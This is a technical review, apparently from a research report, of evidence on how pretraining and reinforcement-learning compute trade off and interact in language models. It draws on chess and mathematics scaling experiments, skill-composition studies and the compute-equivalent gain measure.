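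Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion using functions that transform strings of text. They first used next-token training to teach a model what each function does on its own. They then trained it with RL on problems that apply one function to the output of another, and it learned to handle combinations it had not seen. This ability extended to chains of more than two functions and to a different task whose basic skills the model already had. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these gains. In a blog post on the work, they argue that the pass@k result of Yue and colleagues holds only on tasks where the base model already does well.

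The blog post also reports that RL on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but no better at combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, models trained with RL on each of two skills often scored above 69% on both but almost always failed problems that needed the two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks carries over to the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

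*Composition-RL* (2026) gives an example of RL substituting for a larger base model. The method joins two problems so that a model needs the answer to one before it can solve the other. On test problems in chains of three, it raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 40% to 69%, close to the 70% scored by a 14-billion-parameter model that had only ordinary RL. The gain came from better training problems rather than more compute. Size is an imperfect measure of a base model's strength here, because a 30-billion-parameter model with ordinary RL scored 58%.

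Krishnamurthy and colleagues could not get RL to teach a model to combine skills from scratch. The model could solve each part of a multi-part problem, but RL on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless the fine-tuning data already included some two-part problems. They acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results but do not resolve it. One possible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which a model might occasionally get right unaided, while problems with three to five parts may have been too long for the model to earn a first reward.

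Even when skills learned through RL transfer to new problems, the transfer is uneven. Park, Kaur and Arora (*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes. They learned expressions that split the calculation evenly before long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

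Sun and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using scenes with one complication each, such as a rotating box or gravity. Afterwards, it wrote correct programs for 60–70% of scenes in several combinations of these complications that were not in its training, up from almost none. Its success rate stayed near zero on scenes that required a different kind of solution, such as those with starting positions that make the ball's motion repeat exactly. They conclude that the reward, the mix of data and the difficulty of the tasks determine whether RL sharpens old skills or finds new ones.

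These results complicate the idea that RL is a substitute for pretraining. Even if RL teaches combinations of skills that next-token training on the same data does not, the model still needs the basic skills first. RL replaces pretraining only if a larger pretraining run would also have taught those combinations. The scores of the 14-billion-parameter model in *Composition-RL* suggest that this may sometimes happen.

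### What happened to individual chess moves

In chess, researchers can examine the dispute move by move, because there are few legal moves and a program can check which one is right. Shen and colleagues sampled 128 reasoning traces per puzzle from a 50-million-parameter model and averaged the probability the model then gave each legal move. They compared these averages before and after RL.

If RL were pure sharpening, it would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale the results to sum to one. The best-fitting power rose from 1.05 after 50 steps of RL to 1.35 after 750. A power of 1.35 would turn probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into about 68%, 26% and 6%. Pure sharpening never changes the order of the moves, so it can't make a rare move the most likely one.

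The rule fitted only moderately well. In a related test on the logarithms of the probabilities, uniform sharpening explained 68% of the variation after 50 steps and 56% after 750. RL was therefore doing something else as well, and increasingly so. Shen and colleagues sorted the changes into categories, three of which matter most:

- The correct move was already among the model's top three, and RL made it more likely.
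- The correct move had a probability below 5%, and RL brought it into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, and RL strengthened the wrong move that the model already preferred.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely under the model. On hard puzzles, it more often raised the probability of correct moves that had almost none, but it also more often reinforced wrong moves. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the correct move the most likely, though a different wrong move kept a large share of the probability.

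Reinforced mistakes help explain why RL raised pass@1 so much more than pass@16. A model that becomes more confident in the wrong move is less likely to find the right one in 16 attempts. After RL, the models' reasoning also covered more alternatives but extended no further ahead, and few attempts contained the whole correct line when it was four moves long.

The rescued moves are weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues than they seem. A move with a probability of 1% has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts, so under pass@128 it would usually count as something the model could already do. Shen and colleagues call the same case a discovery. The two groups disagree less about what RL did than about how rare an answer must be before producing it reliably counts as a new skill.

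### Where each view would put the compute

Even if RL mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has, it could still be the best use of the next unit of compute. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers should invest more in pretraining if RL mostly sharpens, and more in RL if it can discover new abilities, but the first recommendation does not necessarily follow. Yue and colleagues tested six RL algorithms, and in every case the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. A gap that large means the base model has a lot of unused ability that more or better RL could bring out, and the base model becomes the limit only when the gap closes. In the terms of the previous section, sharpening implies an elasticity of substitution below 1, with a ceiling that a developer may still be far from reaching.

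On Yuan and colleagues' view, pretraining would teach a wide range of basic skills and RL would teach the model to combine them. Extra RL stays valuable as long as useful combinations remain, but it may not supply a missing basic skill. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the choice between pretraining and RL compute should depend on the task. RL compute does little good where no attempt earns any reward and no partial credit is available. The developer then needs a better base model, or easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

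For the chess models, Shen and colleagues' scaling results favour giving RL a larger share of compute as the total budget grows, even though RL also reinforces mistakes. The best split also depends on the developer's goal. A developer who can easily check many answers cares about pass@k, so has more reason to put compute into pretraining than one whose users see a single answer.

### How little a long attempt can teach

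In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument against relying on RL. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information, but a well-trained model can already predict much of the text. Ord therefore estimates that the model learns at most about 3 bits from each token late in pretraining.

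In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes an entire attempt before it learns anything, and then learns at most one bit.

| Training | Tokens per attempt | Maximum bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, late in the run | – | about 3 |
| RL on reasoning problems, period of OpenAI's o1 | more than 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| RL on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours | about 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

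RL on the longest tasks therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. The token counts are Ord's rough guesses, since the leading companies rarely publish theirs. The gap is even larger per unit of GPU time because generation is slow, which is why *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls RL "doubly inefficient".

An attempt yields at most one bit on average, and only when the success rate is 50%. At 10% the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is only 0.08. A Dwarkesh Podcast piece on bits per sample assumes that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same compute. A model that starts with a very low success rate would then learn almost nothing from each attempt for most of its RL training. A stronger base model skips much of this stretch, so the argument implies that pretraining makes RL more valuable as well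 as being more efficient itself.

Ord notes that his figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that actual learning may fall well short of them in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. He adds that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment rarely is. Graded rewards could carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Even a little extra information can be decisive, as in Sun and colleagues' puzzles, where partial credit got the model to a point where the strict reward could work.

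RL may not need much information if the base model already contains most of what the task requires. In the arithmetic experiment of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, RL had to teach the model which of two methods to use for each of two types of problem. Learning that takes very few bits, and it accounted for most of the rise in accuracy from 47% to 96%. The model had already learned to carry out the methods from worked examples, with feedback on every token. RL can therefore improve a model a lot with little compute when the model needs to learn which of its existing methods to use, but it can take a lot of compute when the model has to learn the methods themselves.

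Factual knowledge is the clearest example of content that is hard to add through RL if pretraining left it out. A model that does not know the melting point of a rare compound learns from a failed attempt only that its guess was wrong, while a single sentence of pretraining text could contain the answer. A search tool can substitute for some pretraining by letting the model look the fact up, but the model still has to recognise what to look up. This argument is based on how the two kinds of training work, not on a direct measurement of how much knowledge RL adds.

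Ord accepts that RL has produced great depth in the areas that companies train on, but he hypothesizes that it brings fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's game-playing systems as precedents. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and a superhuman Go program could not play noughts and crosses. In support, a 2026 piece from the Dwarkesh Podcast observes that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading criteria. The transfer that Yuan and colleagues found is evidence against Ord's hypothesis, but only for tasks whose basic skills the model had already learned.

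### Dearer attempts and recycled solutions

A larger base model also has a drawback for RL, because each attempt takes more compute. A model with three times as many active parameters gets only a third as many attempts of the same length from the same RL budget, so the share of groups that give a signal would have to triple to make up the loss. By the formula for mixed groups, a model that solves 1% of its problems would have to reach just over 3%. For a model that solves 20%, no improvement would be enough, because 83% of its groups already give a signal.

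This weakens the case that RL compute is worth more on a bigger model, but it doesn't apply to all pretraining compute. A developer can train a model of the same size on more text, which improves the base model without increasing the compute needed per attempt. A stronger model can also learn from harder problems, which a count of useful groups doesn't capture.

Pretraining and RL become even harder to separate when developers turn the output of RL into training text. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with RL. The version trained on this reasoning did better than the base model however many attempts they were given, which RL on the base model had not achieved. Shen and colleagues also cite work that moves reasoning data into pretraining and work that starts RL before pretraining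 ends.

RL may need thousands of long attempts to find a good solution, but once that solution is written down, a later model can learn from every token of it. RL compute could therefore replace part of the later model's pretraining, or make that pretraining more valuable. The evidence for this is indirect. DeepSeek-R1 had a far stronger base than its 7-billion-parameter student, so its text passed on the benefits of pretraining as well as RL. The student was also trained on that text during fine-tuning, after its pretraining had ended. Written solutions may not pass on everything that RL teaches, since next-token training did not teach models to combine skills in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues.

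Recycling RL solutions into pretraining data also makes it harder to attribute gains to each kind of compute. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on RL for one model and adds the resulting solutions to the next model's pretraining text. If the new model then reaches the same capability with only 20 units of RL, its RL share will look small and its pretraining unusually productive, although part of that productivity came from the earlier 100 units.

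## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Separating the effects of pretraining and RL requires many base models of known quality, the same RL recipe for each, and enough compute to run every combination. This would be far too expensive at frontier scale, so researchers have used small models. The most complete test is the chess experiment by Shen and colleagues, which also produced a formula linking the two stages.

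### Thirty-six combinations in chess

Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the chess website Lichess. They used eleven pretraining budgets, from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens. The games are written in a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and each move takes four tokens.

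RL took the most compute, with 2,000 steps using about 160 GPU-hours for a 50-million-parameter model. The researchers therefore ran RL on only four model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), starting from several pretraining levels for each, for 36 combinations in total. Every model had the same fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles and the same RL settings on a pool of 62,300 mostly easy puzzles, though some RL runs lasted longer than others. Differences between the finished models should therefore come from pretraining and the amount of RL.

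The formula uses pass@1 on 554 test puzzles of intermediate difficulty (rated 1600 to 2400), where no model was close to the maximum score.

### The joint law, term by term

The fitted law is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 after RL, as a fraction. L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute. C_ref is a reference RL compute fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP, at the top of the experiment's range.

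The formula simplifies an S-shaped curve from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in which the score rises slowly, then faster, then levels off at a ceiling. Most of the chess runs ended before levelling off, and a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute approximates the earlier part of the curve. The function f predicts each run's score at the reference compute from pretraining loss, and g predicts its slope, the points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute, from model size and pretraining tokens.

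The fit for f is

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

The 129.85 multiplies a very small exponential, which is 0.0016 at a loss of 0.50, so the predicted score there is 24%. At a loss of 0.45 the score is 43%. Each 0.054 drop in loss doubles the part of the score above the 3.1% floor. Shen and colleagues estimate that even unlimited pretraining would leave loss on these games at about 0.41. The predicted score f at that loss is about 68%, which is the most that pretraining alone could achieve with RL compute held at 10²⁰ FLOP.

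The slope has the form

g(N, T) = α + β log₁₀ T + γ log₁₀ N

When the researchers refitted the law four times, leaving out a different model size each time, β came out between 0.016 and 0.019 and γ between 0.004 and 0.014. Ten times as many pretraining tokens therefore raise the gain from each tenfold increase in RL by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and a model ten times larger raises it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

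Because most runs used less RL compute than C_ref, the second term usually lowers the score. For example, a model with a loss of 0.45 and a slope of 5.5 points per decade scores 43% with 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, about 38% with 10¹⁹ and about 32% with 10¹⁸.

Pretraining loss predicts the score after RL well, with a rank correlation that rises from 0.93 when C_ref is 10¹⁶ FLOP to 0.99 when it is 10²⁰. RL therefore made the ranking of models follow pretraining loss more closely, rather than letting weaker base models overtake stronger ones. The slope has a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, and adding model size slightly improves the prediction of the slope.

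### More points for stronger bases, but similar log-odds

The form of the law makes pretraining and RL compute interact, since g depends on pretraining. Whether the two kinds of compute are complements depends partly on the scale on which the score is measured. Shen and colleagues fitted f at several reference amounts of RL compute, and the difference between two of these fits is the gain from moving from one amount to the other. The table applies the fits to four example losses.

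| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain from the last decade, points | Gain from the last decade, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| 0.55 | 6% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 2.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 20.4% | 24.2% | 3.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.45 | 17% | 37.7% | 43.1% | 5.5 | 0.23 |

The last tenfold increase in RL compute improves the best of these base models by three times as many accuracy points as the worst, which suggests a multiplicative relationship, but the gains are about equal in log-odds, which suggests an additive one. Every score in the table is below 50%, where measuring in accuracy points tends to enlarge the stronger model's gains, so this is the ambiguous case that Loftus warned about.

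Elsewhere, the log-odds gains differ somewhat between base models. Over the preceding tenfold increase in RL compute, from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the weakest base model gains more than the strongest (0.30 against 0.23). Over the whole of RL, the strongest gains more (1.3 against 0.9), but that comparison relies on a fit for the scores before RL that explains only 70% of their variation. There may be a real interaction on the log-odds scale, but the chess data do not establish one. A developer who wants more puzzles solved can measure gains in accuracy points and accept the multiplicative interpretation.

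Better evidence for complementarity comes from the smallest models, because it does not depend on a choice of scale. Shen and colleagues ran RL on the 20-million-parameter models long enough to estimate where each curve levels off. Across ten runs, the estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and a linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. If those estimates are right, no amount of RL with this recipe would bring the weakest of these models level with the strongest. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would produce the same pattern. However, the evidence covers only one small model size, and the ceilings are less certain because they were fitted rather than observed.

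### How well the law predicts

Shen and colleagues checked the law by leaving out each run in turn, refitting f and g on the other 35, and predicting the omitted run. The typical error was 1.0 points when they used the run's measured pretraining loss and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss from model size and tokens.

These errors are small mainly because f predicts the overall height of each curve so well. Within a single run, the version with predicted loss usually did worse than a flat line at the run's average score. The researchers reply that some runs barely improved under RL, so even a tiny error exceeds the variation to be explained. This is fair, but the slope is the part of the law that describes how pretraining and RL interact, and they acknowledge that it is considerably noisier than f.

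The law's predictions were worse for the largest models. When all the 680-million-parameter runs were left out of the fit, the error on them was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points when any other size was left out. That 4.8-point error is nearly as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in RL for the strongest base model in the table. The law also underestimated two new 410-million-parameter models by 2 and 3 points.

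A run's slope also depends on its position on the S-shaped curve. The slope is proportional to the fraction of the climb completed multiplied by the fraction remaining, so a run that is a tenth of the way up gains points at about a third of the rate of one that is halfway up. The intermediate puzzles avoid the distortion that near-maximum scores caused on the easy ones, but on them the strong models are in the steep part of the curve and the weak ones are near the bottom, which can produce a positive interaction.

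In the formula, f levels off as pretraining tokens increase, because loss has a floor, but g rises with log T without limit. The formula therefore implies that extra text would keep making RL more productive even after it stopped improving the base model's predictions. The fit gives no reason to believe this beyond the range of token counts in the experiment.

### The same tests on mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version on about 860,000 worked solutions and trained it with up to 3,000 steps of RL on school and competition problems. As in chess, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, the relationship tightened as RL compute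 grew, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

This test uses only one model size, so it cannot check the size term in g. It also does not resolve the scale problem, because the fit again uses pass@1.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, reached a less encouraging result. They trained more than 100 models from scratch, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, on 20 to 320 billion tokens of educational web text. They then continued pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuned on worked solutions and ran RL with a right-or-wrong reward. These are their average scores on two sets of mathematics problems, with one answer per problem:

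| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Before RL | After RL | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 |

RL added between 4.4 and 6.0 accuracy points to every base model, which is consistent with an additive effect on that scale. In log-odds, the strongest base model gained 0.31, less than the weaker ones; the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens gained 0.47. Neither comparison supports a positive interaction between pretraining and RL.

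This is fairly easy to reconcile with the chess results. In the smaller model, pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens barely improved the base, so RL had little extra to build on. Qi and colleagues found that gains level off once a model has seen about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Shen and colleagues argue that this need not mean the two stages conflict, because if loss predicts the score after RL, diminishing returns in loss lead to diminishing returns after RL. The *EvoLM* table compares bases of similar strength after one fixed course of RL, so it could easily miss a modest interaction. It does show that more pretraining compute doesn't guarantee a base that responds better to RL.

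Results also depend on how pretraining compute is divided between model size and training tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens uses the same pretraining compute as a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion, but the smaller model scored higher both before and after RL. At 160 billion tokens, however, the larger model was far ahead. A function of total pretraining compute P, such as the ones defined earlier, cannot represent this difference.

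### The subject matter of the pretraining text

*EvoLM* did find an interaction between RL and the mathematical text that Qi and colleagues trained their models on after general pretraining. When they skipped this step, RL sometimes left a model worse than fine-tuning alone had. As they increased the amount of mathematical text, the gain from RL tended to grow, and performance levelled off at around 32 billion tokens.

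In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared changing the subject matter of the pretraining text with increasing model size. They tried two ways to improve on a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. The first was to train a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text, which takes four times the compute. The second was to train the small model on 10 billion more tokens, heavy in mathematics and reasoning, which takes only a fifth more compute.

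The larger model started higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, and finished higher after RL, but RL added no more points than it did for the small model. The extra mathematical text substantially increased the gain from RL. Bansal and colleagues ran RL on every model until it stopped improving, so their gains measure how much RL can improve a model, not how quickly.

Even a very small share of relevant pretraining text can determine the outcome of RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems. Most of the problems shared one story setting. Problems in a second setting looked different but needed the same arithmetic. The researchers varied how many of the simplest problems from the second setting appeared in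 pretraining, then ran the same RL on both settings.

When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, RL did not transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 arithmetic operations, although the model had seen only two-operation examples in that setting. Total pretraining compute was the same throughout. Between 0.1% and 1%, such text and RL are close to perfect complements, and adding more of the text above 1% brings little further gain.

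Zhang and colleagues also tested how the difficulty of the RL problems interacts with pretraining. Pretraining covered problems of 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 when the model trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which were just beyond the pretraining range but which it could still sometimes solve. A stronger base model would sometimes solve even longer problems, so RL problems that suit one base model may be too easy or too hard for another. An experiment that gives every base model the same RL problems, as the chess experiment did, mixes the effect of this mismatch with the effect of pretraining compute.

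These results suggest a limit on how far the chess findings apply to frontier developers. The chess corpus was entirely about chess, whereas a smaller share of general web text is relevant to any one RL task. A frontier developer who adds ten times as much web text might therefore see a weaker interaction than the joint law implies. The maths experiment doesn't settle this, since 70% of its text was mathematical.

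### Starting RL early

RL can improve a model that has had little pretraining. Bansal and colleagues applied it to versions of their 1-billion-parameter model that had seen only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for that size. Pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from about 2% to about 18%. When they started from versions that had seen 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by RL.

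The early result is fragile. Bansal (2026) explains in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, a post on an earlier version of the work, that some random seeds gave no improvement at all between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, and that the published scores for early versions of the model come from the best of four seeds. Two seeds could have almost identical training rewards and very different test scores. This problem went away after about 10 billion tokens, so more pretraining made the results more reliable as well as raising the score.

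On the harder MATH problems, the same post reports that RL without fine-tuning added 5 to 10 points but never matched fine-tuning on worked solutions. The later paper found that RL without fine-tuning did match it once the pretraining text included the extra mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues compared RL with using the same compute for mid-training, their term for further next-token training on problems close to the RL tasks. They counted each RL token as 5/3 of a pretraining token, the same ratio as in the chess experiment (10N to 6N FLOP). A model trained with 20% of this budget on RL had the best pass@1 on problems just beyond its pretraining. One trained with 80% on RL did better on the hardest problems, where the mixture beat RL alone by 10.8%. RL and mid-training were partial substitutes on the easier problems, while on the harder ones a small amount of mid-training made RL more productive.

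### Pretraining, RL and the chance of one success in many attempts

The joint law applies only to pass@1. On pass@16, RL moved the chess models with more than 20 million parameters hardly at all, while pretraining moved them a great deal. The scores of the 680-million-parameter models before RL, which the researchers published on Hugging Face's *Chess SFT Models* page, show the contrast:

| Pretraining tokens | pass@1 | pass@16 |
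|---|---|---|
| 0.32 billion | 7.8% | 35.5% |
| 3.2 billion | 32.4% | 71.9% |
| 32 billion | 44.2% | 80.4% |

A hundred times as much pretraining more than doubled pass@16.

Fine-tuning before RL may explain part of RL's weak effect on pass@16. Bansal and colleagues found that RL slightly lowered pass@32 on GSM8K when it followed fine-tuning, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they applied it directly to a base model. They suspect that a model that has already seen worked solutions has less left to discover. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned every chess model on worked reasoning before RL, so their flat pass@16 curves may not reflect RL in general.

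The *EvoLM* models also went through fine-tuning, and their pass@16 on mathematics still rose by 9 to 13 points after RL. But in a separate test by Qi and colleagues, pass@16 fell sharply after four passes through the RL problems, while one-answer accuracy kept improving until between eight and sixteen passes. RL can therefore raise or lower pass@16, depending on how long it runs.

### The best RL recipe depends on the base model

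Most of these experiments give every base model the same RL recipe, which keeps the comparison controlled but may be unfair to some models. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best recipe for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They split a fixed number of attempts among attempts per problem, problems per batch and updates.

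The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. On problems that the base model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, it leveled off at about 512 attempts. On problems that the base model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number was smaller, because many extra attempts went to problems where no attempt succeeded. The three base models reached their limits at different points, and the researchers suggest this is because a model's initial success rate determines how often its attempts are rewarded during RL.

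Training stability also depended on how well the problems matched the model. Two common additions to the training objective, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for varied output, helped on easy problems but destabilised training on hard ones.

Shen and colleagues used eight attempts per puzzle for every chess model. More of the puzzles are easy for a stronger base model, and Cheng and colleagues found that on easy problems, more attempts per problem work better at high compute budgets. Using eight attempts throughout may therefore have held back the strongest chess models in their longest runs, which would make the measured interaction too small. The size of this bias is uncertain, because Bansal and colleagues found that 5 and 64 attempts per problem usually led to similar final scores with their 1-billion-parameter model.

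Choosing a recipe separately for each base model would give a more accurate estimate of how much pretraining helps RL, but it would multiply the compute of an experiment that already needs a lot.

### Large models and other domains

The largest pretraining run in the chess experiment used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The main phase of pretraining for Microsoft AI's reasoning model used about 100,000 times as much. The maths model of Shen and colleagues, at roughly 10²¹ FLOP, was also several thousand times smaller than Microsoft AI's. The researchers caution that their exponents describe a controlled setting and should not be used as quantitative predictions for language models.

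Nobody appears to have published a sweep of both stages on language models of frontier size. The nearest test is that of Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, who ran RL on the open Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They could vary the size of the base model but not how it was pretrained. They modelled the error rate, 1 − pass@1, with a power law:

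log(error) = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

C is RL compute and k is the rate at which RL reduces errors. k rises with model size N and then levels off, reaching half its maximum at N₀ parameters. Most of the increase came below 32 billion parameters. On this scale, the multiplicative reading holds among small models and the additive reading is close to right among large ones. A fit on models up to 32 billion parameters correctly predicted k for the 72-billion-parameter model. The same formula also fitted the Llama 3 family, from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

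This is weaker evidence for an interaction than it seems, because the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. In the chess fits, the last tenfold increase in RL compute removes about 2% of the weakest base model's errors and about 9% of the strongest's, even though their gains in log-odds are nearly equal. A larger k for larger models could reflect the same effect. The flattening above 32 billion parameters is probably more useful to a developer, because it suggests that enlarging an already large base model does little to speed up RL.

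The straight line in the joint law must fail eventually, since pass@1 cannot exceed 100%. The strongest base in the table is at 43% and gains 5.5 points with each tenfold increase in RL compute, so it would need about ten more such increases to reach 100%. The ceilings estimated for the 20-million-parameter models would stop progress much sooner.

An unbounded performance scale would help test whether the interaction between pretraining and reinforcement learning compute depends on measuring accuracy. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on two video games, without pretraining. Predictions of the average game score failed at larger budgets. They then had every pair of agents compete for the higher score on the same levels and computed Elo ratings, which rise with the odds of beating an opponent. The ratings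 rose by about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute, and the fitted line remained accurate at compute budgets up to 100 times larger. Repeating the chess experiment and fitting the joint law in log-odds as well as in accuracy would show whether the interaction appears on both scales.

Two papers from November 2026 test parts of the account in other ways. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* finds that better pretraining increases the optimal share of post-training compute to spend on RL rather than fine-tuning, which agrees in direction with the steeper slopes in chess. *Beyond Validation Loss* studies models that control robots and finds that pretraining checkpoints with similar pass@1 can respond differently to RL. Checkpoints with a higher chance of at least one success in many attempts did better after RL, and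 the last checkpoint was not always the best starting point. In robotics, where data are limited and long pretraining can overfit, longer pretraining may not produce a better base model for RL.

All the language-model experiments also train and test on either mathematics or chess, where a program can check every answer. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics helped on other mathematics tests, but added very little on code and science questions and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to a base model and saw essentially no change on six tests outside mathematics. An index such as the ECI averages over many subjects, and a larger pretraining run improves most of them at once. The slope from a single-subject experiment therefore overstates how much a tenfold increase in RL compute on that subject would raise such an index. To get comparable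 gains, a frontier developer has to spread its RL compute over many kinds of task.

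## How much pretraining compute reinforcement learning is worth, and whether that changes with the base model

In the controlled experiments, the way researchers scored the models often determined whether RL helped stronger base models more than weaker ones. The compute-equivalent gain reduces this problem by measuring the benefit of RL in units of pretraining compute. Outsiders can also estimate it roughly for commercial models, which they cannot retrain, by comparing published scores.

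### The origin of the measure

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much additional training compute would improve a model as much as a given technique applied after its initial training. These techniques include letting the model use tools such as a web browser, improving the prompt, generating several answers and picking the best, and fine-tuning on specially generated data. The measure helps compare techniques that improve different tasks, since ten points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten points on a coding test.

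The estimates come from published results rather than new experiments. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

The survey came out nine months before OpenAI's o1, so it does not cover reasoning models, but the definition works for them too. A gain applies only to the task or index used to measure it. RL on maths problems could be worth a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute on a maths test and almost none on translation. The gain also doesn't account for the compute that RL uses. A fivefold gain is excellent if RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining did, but poor if it takes ten times as much, because the developer could have got a larger gain by using that compute for more pretraining.

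### Two ways for the gain to grow

For base models that have had no RL, score can be plotted as a curve against the logarithm of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better training software as a shift of this curve to the left, because a developer then needs less compute for any given score. RL shifts the curve in the same way. The vertical distance between the old and new curves is the number of points that RL adds, ΔS, and the horizontal distance is the compute-equivalent gain, G.

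If every decade of pretraining adds s points over that distance, then, as shown earlier,

G = 10^(ΔS/s)

Both ΔS and s can change as the base model improves.

| Case | Points RL adds (ΔS) | Points per decade of pretraining (s) | Compute-equivalent gain (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker base | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stronger base, RL adds more | 15 | 10 | 32 |
| Stronger base, pretraining adds less | 10 | 6.7 | 32 |
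| Stronger base, both add half as much | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The gain rises from 10 to 32 if RL adds 15 points instead of 10, or if RL still adds 10 points but a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds only 6.7 instead of 10. In the second case, RL works no better than before and pretraining has become less effective, so a developer who saw the gain rise might wrongly conclude that larger base models respond better to RL. The opposite mistake is also possible, because RL that adds half as many points to a stronger base can still be worth the same factor of pretraining compute if a tenfold increase in that compute also adds half as many points.

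Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute is likely to add less at larger scales, because loss approaches a floor. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase removes 20% of the remaining distance to the floor, the score rises by one point for every 0.004 drop in loss, and RL always adds 10 points.

| Distance of the base model's loss from the floor | Points from the next decade of pretraining | Compute-equivalent gain of RL |
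|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.160 | 8.0 | 19 |
| 0.128 | 6.4 | 48 |
| 0.102 | 5.1 | 166 |

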